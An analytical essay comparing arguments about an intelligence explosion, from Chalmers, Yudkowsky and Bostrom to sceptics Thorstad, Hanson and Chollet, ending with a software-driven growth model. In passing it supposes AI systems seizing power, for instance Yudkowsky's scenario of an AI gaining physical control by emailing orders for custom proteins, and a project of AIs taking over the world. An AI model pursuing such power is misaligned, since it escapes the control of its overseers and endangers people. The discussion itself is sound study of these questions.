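Moravec's equations contain no dates to check, but Kurzweil reports that Moravec's 1999 book *Robot* described the robots of the 2040s as humanity's "evolutionary heirs". Solomonoff's starting point was that $100 million would buy computing power equal to 10,000 brains in 2025. This cannot be checked because he did not say how much computing a brain does.

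Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023, but the range of dates he predicted has not yet passed. AI systems already outdo nearly everyone at some intellectual work, including parts of mathematics, so whether he was right may depend on how many abilities "greater than human" has to cover. He thought that if there was to be no singularity, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s, but it did not.

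In 2024 Kurzweil wrote that the world was still on schedule. He reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, a doubling roughly every 16 months. The formula in the appendix to his 2005 book implies about a 220,000-fold increase by 2023. At the actual pace, the shortfall amounts to about six years of progress, which matters little for a forecast about 2045. The doubling time also grew longer, which is a bigger problem for his theory because the theory predicts that it should shorten.

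Kurzweil was more accurate about what computers would do than about how they would learn to do it. He thought the most compelling way to get the software of intelligence was to scan the brain and copy its design. He and Solomonoff both expected machines to read the world's text once they could understand language. Developers instead taught machines language by training them on that text.

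## The philosophical case: Chalmers, Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Good's argument works only if the machines' ability grows faster than the difficulty of each new design. Solomonoff and Moravec built assumptions of this kind into their equations but gave few reasons to believe them. The philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom later defended the assumption directly, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit.

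### Chalmers: from AI to AI++

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine. In his argument, "AI" means a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument goes like this:

1. There will be AI before long.
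2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every step also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead.

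For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He later gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role in a reply to 26 commentaries, also called *The Singularity*. His reason was that intelligence may have evolved only through extraordinary luck, and observers would exist only on planets that had that luck.

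The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Having children is not extendible, because parents cannot improve the process to produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain may not be either, since even an exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. But people can improve almost every computer program and most machine-learning methods. Developers have taken the machine-learning route and have extended it many times since 2010.

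### The proportionality thesis

The third premise is the intelligence explosion itself. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

Suppose that people score 100 on some scale of intelligence, and the best machine they can design scores 110. According to the thesis, because this machine is 1.1 times as intelligent as its designers, it can design a machine at least 1.1 times as good as the best they could design, which gives a score of at least 121. If intelligence keeps growing by 10 per cent a generation, the 49th machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as people. The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

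The process also can't start unless people can design machines that score higher than they do. If people scored 100 and could only design machines that scored 90, those machines would design machines that scored 81, and there would be no explosion even though the thesis was true. If the thesis is false, the gains may shrink so quickly that they never add up to much, as they would if each design were twice as hard as the one before.

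The thesis doesn't specify how long each generation takes. If each were 10 per cent more intelligent than the last and took two years, a hundredfold increase would take 98 years. Chalmers gets from AI+ to AI++ within decades by adding that the machines would run on much faster hardware than brains. If each generation were also twice as fast as the last, infinitely many generations would fit into four years, as in the series that Ord credits to Solomonoff. Chalmers doesn't expect physics to allow that, but he thinks both speed and intelligence could go far beyond the human level before reaching physical limits.

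Chalmers's main evidence for the thesis is that small differences in ability between people seem to make large differences to what they design. He remarks that Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. The example is suggestive, but it cannot show that the gain was proportionate, because nobody has a scale for comparing the difference in intelligence between the two people with the difference in what they design. Chalmers accepts that the choice of scale matters, because an argument that succeeds on one measure of intelligence will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. He therefore relies on measures that roughly match people's intuitions about what counts as far more intelligent.

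A teacher in an audience at Berkeley used an analogy to show how much the argument depends on the thesis. If people trained a superteacher, who was better than any existing teacher at everything teachers do, including training teachers, the superteacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers replied that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and that the limits of the brain would eventually reduce the gains. His reply is convincing, but it means that the form of Good's argument is not enough to prove its conclusion, which also requires designing machines to differ from teaching in the way the thesis describes. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on the thesis, since he thought the success of his argument might largely depend on it.

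### Three kinds of obstacle

Chalmers also shows that the argument works without a general measure of intelligence. It needs only an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link from that ability to others that people care about. An explosion could still fail in three ways.

Structural obstacles would prevent any ability from amplifying itself. Human intelligence might already be near the upper limit, people might be unable to design anything more intelligent than themselves, or returns might diminish. Chalmers considers diminishing returns the most serious obstacle. He replies that a 10 per cent gain in ability would probably lead to breakthroughs that increase ability by more than 10 per cent. Even if it didn't, he argues, a large increase in speed would have some of the same effects as an intelligence explosion.

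Correlation obstacles would keep the explosion narrow. Machines might become ever better at programming without getting much better at science or making peace. With manifestation obstacles, or defeaters, people or machines would be able to continue but would not. A disaster or a shortage of energy might stop them, or they might choose to stop. Chalmers thought a lack of motivation, or deliberate prevention, was the most likely reason for an explosion not to happen. But when he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government would prevent one, they agreed that it would not, because a foreign power might then get there first.

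### Yudkowsky: a mind that improves itself

Chalmers wrote about machines that design their successors, but Yudkowsky was more interested in a machine that redesigns itself. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) listed "recursive self-enhancement" among the reasons AI might go far beyond the human level very quickly, along with extra hardware and the speed of transistors compared with neurons.

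Yudkowsky explained the idea more fully in a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for a sudden explosion. In the 1960s the engineer Douglas Engelbart led a team that used computer tools to build better computer tools, and its inventions included the mouse. Hanson asked why a small team of AIs should take over the world when Engelbart's team did not come close. Yudkowsky attributed the difference mainly to "recursivity", his word for how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for that competitor or changes its structure. Engelbart's tools helped people work, but they did not change the brains that had invented the tools.

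According to a summary of his December 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky predicted from this that a process good at improving other processes should either stall or explode when turned on itself. He thought it extremely unlikely to progress at anything like a human pace. AI progress has so far neither stalled nor exploded, although AI systems now write most of their developers' code. This doesn't fully test the prediction, because people still direct the research and pay for the computers.

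### Returns on reinvested thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) turned the dispute into a question about returns on investment. He asked how much more thinking power an AI gets back when it uses some of what it has to improve itself, and how soon it can reinvest the gain.

He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor produced an average of 1.0006 new ones, a number called k. Because k was above 1, the reaction sustained itself, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The growth was this slow only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerged late, from the breakdown of short-lived atoms. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. So k determined whether the reaction would grow, and the delay greatly slowed its growth.

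Yudkowsky does not claim that minds behave like uranium, but he uses k to sort opinions about AI into three groups:

- **Below 1, a "fizzle".** Each equal gain in performance takes several times as much effort as the last, so an AI that reinvests its gains soon comes to a halt.
- **Slightly above 1, a "combustion".** AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy, and no single system matters much. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the economy would come to double every month to every year.
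- **Well above 1, with quick reinvestment, an explosion.** One system improves its own software or acquires more computers, and uses the gains to do so again.

Yudkowsky holds the third view. He expects an AI to prefer investments with quick returns, because a return of 0.1 per cent an hour compounds to more than 6,000 times the original investment in a year. It would therefore rewrite its software or rent computers before waiting for someone to build a chip factory.

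Yudkowsky found evidence for more than one of these views. Chess programs needed exponentially more computing for steady gains in their ratings, which looks like a fizzle. But by the time he wrote, the program Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points higher than Deep Blue, the IBM machine that had beaten the world champion, and used about a fifth as much computing. More hardware and better software evidently bring different returns. He concluded that no single historical curve could settle the matter, and proposed that researchers work out how returns depend on each kind of investment, then check their models against all the cases at once. He posed this as an open problem and did not offer a value for k.

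### The appeal to human evolution

Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting high returns is the history of the human brain. Natural selection is very inefficient. In a population of 100,000, a mutation that raises an animal's reproductive success by 3 per cent has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through the whole population, and takes about 768 generations to do so. Yet this process turned something like an ape's brain into a human one within a few million years. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, progress should have slowed dramatically. But the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

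Throughout this history, natural selection got no better at designing brains, even after it had produced cleverer ones. An AI that worked on itself would become a better designer with every success. Yudkowsky argues that if a designer of fixed ability made steady progress, one whose ability kept growing should make accelerating progress.

The argument depends on how much improvement took place in each period, which nobody can measure directly. The species are only convenient markers. Brain size grew at a steady or slightly increasing rate, but Yudkowsky thinks better organisation accounts for most of the difference between people and chimpanzees, so size is a poor measure of improvement.

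Selection for intelligence also probably became stronger as our ancestors came to compete more with their wits. If so, the same progress may have required more and more selection pressure, which would suggest diminishing returns. Yudkowsky replies that mutations with very small benefits hardly ever spread, so the benefit of each one cannot have fallen very far. He concedes that competition for mates might have disproportionately rewarded slight gains in intelligence. In that case, a mutation's benefit to the animal would be a poor measure of how much it improved the animal's thinking.

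The problem of luck that led Chalmers to demote his own evolutionary argument is less serious here. If several extremely improbable steps led to human intelligence, they should be spread fairly evenly over the history of life. The last few million years are such a short part of that history that they probably don't include one.

A larger gap remains even if Yudkowsky is right about all this. The fossil record stops at human intelligence, so we cannot tell from it whether the next improvements would be harder. Natural selection also favored survival and reproduction, whereas k depends on how good a mind is at designing minds. Yudkowsky answers part of this by arguing that engineers can reach designs that evolution almost never finds, such as a freely turning wheel, and that people reason too badly for the human brain to be near the best possible design. This is a good reason to think improvement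 is possible, but a weaker reason to think it would be fast.

He was therefore vague about speed, writing that the period between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence might last "months or years, or days or seconds". He was more confident that one project would pull far ahead of the rest. He was also more confident that an explosion could begin well before any machine met Good's definition of ultraintelligence, since a machine could be excellent at computer science but poor at persuading people. In his example, the AI gains power over the physical world by learning to predict the structure of proteins, then ordering custom proteins by email and building tiny machines with them. AlphaFold, a specialised program from Google DeepMind, largely solved the prediction problem in 2020, so that step did not need a superintelligence.

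### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses the speed of a take-off as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making a system more intelligent. People supply all of it at first, but after what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, so the higher it is, the less intelligence a given effort adds.

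Suppose a system past the crossover does all the work of improving itself, and its optimisation power equals its intelligence. Intelligence and recalcitrance both start at 1, and the rate of improvement is measured per year. The table shows how long the system takes to reach higher levels of intelligence.

| Intelligence reached | Recalcitrance stays constant | Recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence | Recalcitrance falls in proportion to intelligence |
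|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.3 months | 1 year | 6 months |
| 10 | 2.3 years | 9 years | 10.8 months |
| 100 | 4.6 years | 99 years | 11.9 months |
| 1,000 | 6.9 years | 999 years | just under 12 months |

With constant recalcitrance, growth is exponential and intelligence doubles every 8.3 months. With rising recalcitrance, the extra difficulty cancels out the extra ability, so the system improves itself by the same amount every year, forever, without an explosion. Only falling recalcitrance makes each doubling faster than the last, and intelligence would then become infinite after exactly one year.

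Bostrom expected optimisation power to rise, because a promising project would attract more people and money, and the system would then begin to contribute. He also thought recalcitrance was likely to fall. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reports that in Bostrom's model intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its original level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Bostrom calls a take-off fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or longer. He thought a fast or moderate take-off was likely, but did not rule out a slow one.

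The ratio cannot show which column of the table is right, because recalcitrance is defined as effort divided by the progress it brings, so the equation fits any history. The forecast depends entirely on Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance, one of which concerns data. He distinguishes a system's algorithms from its content, meaning its knowledge and stored skills. Adding content can be slow and difficult, which makes it a source of recalcitrance. But a machine that had just learned to read with real understanding could quickly absorb whole libraries. Bostrom calls an unused stock like this an overhang. Computers that a better program could take over at once would be another overhang.

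*Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, calls the case for a relatively fast take-off one of the book's most controversial arguments, and the writer of the notes does not think it succeeds. In the discussion, a reader objected that both overhangs seemed to have been used up already, and that each could speed things up only once anyway. For text, the objection looks stronger now. Developers trained their models on much of the internet to give them general abilities, so a newly capable model would not have a large body of unread text to learn from.

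### How the three cases compare

| Writer | What is likely | How fast | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Superintelligence, unless a defeater intervenes | Human-level AI within centuries, then decades or less for each further step | Brains are machines, software can be improved, and small differences in ability matter |
| Yudkowsky | An explosion, probably in one project | Seconds to years | Human evolution, and the flaws in human reasoning |
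| Bostrom | A fast or moderate take-off | Minutes to years | Rising effort, and reasons to expect low recalcitrance |

Chalmers makes the most modest claim. In 2010 he thought human-level AI was more likely than not to arrive before 2100, but he would have been surprised to see it before 2040. His conclusion would be true even if superintelligence took several decades to follow, which Bostrom would call a slow take-off. Evidence for his conclusion is therefore not enough to support the other two forecasts.

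All three arguments, however, depend on much the same assumption about returns. If every generation takes the same time, the proportionality thesis implies that recalcitrance does not rise when machines do all the work, and that k stays above 1. None of the three measured this. Chalmers relied on intuition, Yudkowsky on the evolutionary record of brains, which machines may not resemble, and Bostrom on a judgement about which improvements would be easy. Thorstad argues that claims of such extraordinary growth need far stronger evidence, especially since good ideas in most fields have become harder to find.

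## The sceptics' case against an explosion

David Thorstad argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect an intelligence explosion, though he does not try to prove that one is impossible. Robin Hanson objects mainly to the idea that a single project could get far ahead of everyone else. The AI researcher François Chollet rejects the view of intelligence that the whole argument relies on.

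### Growth that has to last

Thorstad questions a stricter hypothesis than years of progress happening within months. On this hypothesis, AI systems improve themselves, and their general intelligence grows at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that machines can have general intelligence and may come close to the human level. He doubts only that their intelligence would grow so fast for so long.

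Many things grow explosively for a while and then slow down. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in a famous model from 1960 it reached infinity in 2026. It is now 2026, and the population is a little over eight billion. Thorstad expects AI progress to slow down too, because good ideas become harder to find, bottlenecks appear, resources and physical laws set limits, and extra computing adds less and less intelligence.

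### How quickly research gets harder

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where people catch the easy fish first and each later catch takes longer. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s.

The best-known measurements come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* For computer chips, they started from Moore's law, taking the number of transistors on a chip to double every two years. They divided the relevant research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers by the average pay of highly educated workers to find how many researchers the money could have hired. Between 1971 and 2014 this number rose 18-fold, while the doubling time stayed about the same. The published version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues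 (2020), gives the same figure. The rise was 8-fold under a narrower definition of chip research and 26-fold under a broader one. Overlooking early spending would exaggerate the rise, so they included firms that are no longer household names, such as Fairchild.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions how surprising this is. Chips were about 32 million times as dense as in 1970, so the next doubling would add about 32 million times as many transistors to the same area as the first doubling did.

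The usual reply to such figures is that research effort would also grow if AI did the research. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter article from February 2026, predicts that the effective workforce of each leading American AI company will grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands. Thorstad answers that ideas get harder to find because of the problem itself, regardless of who works on it. Both points can be true, so the outcome depends on whether the difficulty grows faster than the workforce.

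The 18-fold rise in chip research over 43 years means that each doubling took about 14 per cent more research than the one before. The table uses this figure for a rough test of the four-year series that Ord credits to Solomonoff, in which AI does all the research and the first doubling takes two years.

| Measure of chip research | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Extra research for each doubling | Time for endlessly many doublings |
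|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 8-fold | 10% | 4.5 years |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 14% | 4.7 years |
| Broad | 26-fold | 16% | 4.8 years |
| Break-even | 3-million-fold | 100% | no limit |

The calculation keeps the unrealistic assumptions of the original series. Even so, the sceptics' favourite example is weak evidence for their case. Chip research did get harder, but so much more slowly than chips improved that the added difficulty alone would hardly have delayed an explosion.

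Figures for the whole American economy favour the sceptics much more. Bloom and colleagues find that research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while the growth that a given amount of research produces has fallen 41-fold. Even if productivity had grown by 2 per cent a year, it would have risen less than fivefold over that time, so growth would have slowed if the number of researchers had risen only in step with productivity. How quickly research gets harder therefore varies greatly between fields, and economists have since tried to estimate it for AI software.

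A hundred thousand AI agents may also be worth much less than a hundred thousand researchers. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that agents built from similar models tend to propose similar solutions, and that people still have to supervise them. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert also thinks AI is good at improving a single measurement, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. He expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential. Supervision would be less of a limit if AI systems learned to choose the tasks, but agents could still duplicate each other's work. Bloom and colleagues report no consensus on how much duplication reduces the value of extra researchers.

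### Bottlenecks and the value of extra computing

The slowest part of a process limits how fast the whole can run. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of the work in an algorithm becomes instantaneous and the rest is unchanged, the algorithm runs only ten times as fast. The same applies to research, some of which depends on mining, building factories and generating power. But a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI progress into a year. A bottleneck of this size would rule out the hypothesis that Thorstad argues against, but not an explosion in the looser sense.

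Researchers can also work around some shortages. A reader commenting on Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper argued that developers who run short of data can look for algorithms that need less of it, or use more computing power to generate it. The reader still thought data a more plausible bottleneck than the others, because generating it artificially might not work.

Thorstad's point about computing is harder to answer. He cites a study that found exponential increases in computing brought only steady gains in Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, the same pattern Yudkowsky had noted in chess. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and Thorstad doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. Whether gains look steady or exponential depends partly on the scale. In chess ratings, every 400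 points multiply a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. But nobody has shown which scale corresponds to the ability to do AI research, and anyone forecasting an explosion needs to know that.

The same uncertainty weakens Bostrom's argument for falling recalcitrance. Bostrom supposed that computer capacity had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, so each extra unit of capacity would have taken less effort than the last. Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant, but this barely weakens the argument. Effort rose 18-fold while the number of transistors rose 3-million-fold, so each added transistor still took far less effort than before. His other objection, that capacity is not intelligence, is much more serious. If each equal gain in intelligence takes another doubling of computing, recalcitrance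 rises even while capacity keeps doubling every 18 months.

### The burden of proof

Thorstad argues that Bostrom's other reasons either support only modest gains or lack evidence. A machine might improve by absorbing the Library of Congress, but humanity already has that knowledge and has made only limited progress with it. A single clever insight might produce superintelligence, but Bostrom gives no evidence that it will. Thorstad also objects that Chalmers's example of Alan Turing comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. One such case cannot show that returns stay high through a long series of improvements. Thorstad adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but did not design a computer.

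These criticisms are mostly right, but they show only that the arguments are weak. Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible" in his 2022 working paper and "undersupported" in the published version. The later claim is easier to defend but weaker, because a bad argument for an explosion is not evidence against one. Whether to expect an explosion then depends partly on how unlikely it seemed to begin with. Thorstad considers it extraordinary and therefore demands extraordinary evidence. But his working paper also mentions a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, in which the median estimate was a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI. Ten per cent is low, but people do not usually give such odds to something they consider extraordinary.

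Another reader of Harris's summary pointed out that standard economic growth models predict faster-than-exponential growth even when ideas get harder to find, if AI can do most kinds of work and the economy can turn its output into more AI workers. A defender of the paper replied that it was about intelligence, not economic output, and had never presented diminishing returns as decisive.

### One project or a whole economy

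Hanson accepts that machine intelligence could make the economy grow much faster, but he doubts that one team could do this alone. In 2008, early in his debate with Yudkowsky, he imagined a company called UberTool that secretly improves its tools for making tools until it can take over most industries. He thought this unrealistic because most tools need "thousands of small insights", which come from a large community of builders and users. Competitors also learn from one another, especially when they share standards.

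In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson identified their main disagreement as whether a few powerful insights into the general design of minds remain undiscovered. If they do, a team that finds one could build an AI that finds the next before anyone else, and so on. Yudkowsky thought such insights existed, partly because people had so completely outdone chimpanzees. Hanson replied that language had let people accumulate culture, which explains their success without any great advance in brain design. He expected superintelligent machines to owe most of their ability to vast knowledge and computing power, and only a little to new designs.

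*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) searches about 700 pages of their arguments for predictions that later events had tested, and gives Hanson a slight lead. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a person's, but progress since 2012 has depended on enormous increases in computing. He also expected AI systems to have trouble sharing what they learned, or improvements to their designs. Developers have since settled largely on one kind of neural network, the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with language, speech and images alike. Hanson's worst mistake was to see promise in Cyc, a database of facts that people entered by hand. Yudkowsky dismissed it, and today's leading models don't need it.

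Large general models offer some evidence for both sides. They have a fairly simple design and learn to write code, translate and answer medical questions, which fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on general ability. He later claimed GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, as evidence for his side, though according to the 2023 review the debate contains no clear prediction of such a model. But these models got their breadth by training on a large share of what people have written, which fits Hanson's view that accumulated knowledge matters most.

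The strongest evidence on the other side is AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned Go in 2017 without studying any human games. Within three days of playing against itself, it had surpassed what people had learned about the game over centuries. Hanson considered this weak evidence because Go is a narrow task, and DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II started from human games. Language models now learn partly from their own attempts at problems that software can mark, and in those fields human text may be more of a starting point than a permanent requirement.

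No single project is far ahead of the others, although Lambert sees two or three companies consolidating their lead. This supports Hanson's view so far, but it doesn't test Yudkowsky's forecast of a runaway project, because people still direct AI research.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

Chollet, who created a popular software library for building neural networks, published *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* in 2017. He argued that intelligence cannot exist apart from a body, a culture and a set of problems. He suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body might die within a few days, and noted that children who grow up in the wild do not develop human intelligence. In his view, people solve problems mainly with tools, books and institutions that took thousands of years to develop. He concluded that civilisation as a whole might build a superhuman AI, but that this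 AI could not build a greater one alone, just as no single person could.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that most of those problems have no pattern to learn, whereas the real world is full of patterns. For example, a simple rule for predicting a possibly biased coin puts the chance of heads at (heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2), which is about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule can learn any bias, and does only slightly worse than guessing if the coin is fair. One method can therefore be far more general than another in the real world.

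Chollet also observed that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that human brains are all nearly the same size and design, so we can learn little from their differences about a machine that is much larger or a million times faster. The gap in ability between species is wider, since humans have built rockets and even the cleverest chimpanzee has not.

Modern language models weaken Chollet's argument in a way neither man discussed. Training on human text gives them much of the culture that a child raised in the wild lacks, and they can use many of the same software tools as people. A narrower version of the argument survives, because text contains only what people have already written down, and some further discoveries will have to wait for experiments.

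Chollet's other main argument was that self-improving systems are common and do not explode. Factory robots help make better factory robots, and scientific knowledge helps people acquire more of it, but he argued that other parts of the system always limit the improvement. He thought science had made roughly linear progress despite exponential growth in effort. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science but blamed badly run institutions. He pointed to the world economy, which has grown exponentially because people keep finding ways around shortages. Its growth refutes Chollet's claim that such systems cannot grow exponentially in practice, but steady exponential growth is not an explosion. Yudkowsky also guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, waiting for experiments might limit the gain to a factor of 50, which would still be an explosion despite the severe bottleneck.

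### What each objection would rule out

| Objection | Tells against | Condition for it to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find | Any explosion | Difficulty grows at least as fast as AI's capacity for research |
| Extra computing adds little intelligence | Any explosion | Better software does not make up the difference |
| Bottlenecks and physical limits | Any explosion, if they take effect early | Slow steps already take up much of the time that research needs |
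| Agents duplicate work and need supervision | A sudden explosion | AI does not learn to direct large research projects |
| Progress comes from many small insights | A local explosion | Competitors can keep copying one another |
| Intelligence depends on culture and tools | A sudden or local explosion | AI cannot get most of what it needs from text and software |
| The arguments lack evidence | Confidence that an explosion will happen | Nobody finds better evidence |

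Someone could accept all of Hanson's case and still expect an explosion that many companies share. Thorstad's point about the burden of proof is a reason to doubt confident forecasts of an explosion, but it does not justify equal confidence that there will be none. Only the first three objections could rule out every kind of explosion, and whether each does depends on a quantity. The figures for chips and for the whole economy point in opposite directions, so the most important evidence has to come from AI research itself.

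## The present-day case for an explosion driven by software alone

In 2025 the researchers Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked what would happen if AI systems did all AI research while the supply of computer chips stayed the same. Better software would let the same chips run more and better artificial researchers, who would then improve the software again. If this loop were strong enough, it would produce a software-driven intelligence explosion. Progress would accelerate if the efficiency of AI software doubled more than once each time research effort doubled. Eth and Davidson estimated that it doubles between one and four times, as Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

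Both co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues that put the argument to policymakers in September 2026. So did Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz, the chief scientific officer of Microsoft. These three signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek trade report, so the paper does not commit their employers. The paper concludes that a software-driven explosion is possible on the present evidence, which it calls preliminary and sometimes mixed.

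### Why software comes first

AI could speed up its own progress by improving chips as well as software. But a better chip design is useless until someone makes the chips, and new factories and data centres take years to build, whereas a developer can use a better model to help develop the next one almost immediately. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on software, which they take to include data and the organisation of research as well as algorithms and code. They add that better hardware would make an explosion more likely still.

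Software can also be copied. The leading companies employ only thousands of researchers, but once an AI system matched an expert, its developer could run as many copies as its chips allowed. The paper estimates this number for OpenAI, which has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the paper treats as one researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the figure for a day's work is wrong by a factor of ten.

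These figures assume that an expert-level system would need no more computing power to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would use all its capacity for running models on research, leaving none for customers. But even a tenth of the lowest would be 200,000 researchers.

The workforce could then grow without any new chips. If better software halves the computing that an artificial researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many. The price of running a model of a given ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. If software accounted for the whole fall, the workforce would grow 100-fold in between eight months and just over two years. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall, so the growth would take longer. By comparison, the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold.

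### The model, step by step

Most analyses of this loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in a whole economy:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. For AI it usually means software efficiency, so doubling A halves the compute a developer needs for the same result. The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the units. For a sense of scale, Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

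The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because researchers get in one another's way and duplicate work.

The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

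growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

The growth rate that a fixed team can achieve falls by 24 per cent with every doubling of A if β is 0.4, and by 43 per cent if β is 0.8. A team of constant size therefore always slows down, and progress in Jones's economy stays steady only because the number of researchers keeps rising. To hold the growth rate constant, L^λ must rise as fast as A^β, so A grows λ/β times as fast as L. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort. For example, if the research workforce doubles once a year and software efficiency doubles 1.5 times a year, r is 1.5.

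Full automation changes where the labour comes from. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour is the compute available to run them, C, multiplied by their efficiency:

L = C × A

Solomonoff and Moravec had made the same move for computers that do the research on faster computers. Substituting C × A for L in Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A again gives the growth rate:

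growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

In a software-driven explosion C stays fixed, so whether progress accelerates depends on the last exponent. If λ is greater than β, or equivalently r > 1, the growth rate rises with every improvement and progress accelerates. If the two are equal, A grows exponentially. If λ is smaller, progress slows down, even though AI does all the research and its workforce keeps growing. Good's argument left out the premise that λ is greater than β, which people can try to measure when it is stated in this form.

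Values of r from different papers may not be directly comparable, because Ord uses the letter for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Acceleration begins when r exceeds 1 under either definition. But when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5 under the definition above and 1.2 under Ord's.

### A worked example

Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. The table shows how long further doublings take for three values of β.

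| Doublings completed | Efficiency compared with the start | β = 0.4 (r = 1.5) | β = 0.6 (r = 1) | β = 0.8 (r = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 5 | 32× | 23 months | 30 months | 40 months |
| 10 | 1,024× | 35 months | 5 years | 10 years |
| 20 | about a million times | 43 months | 10 years | 50 years |
| Endlessly many | no limit | 46 months | no limit | no limit |

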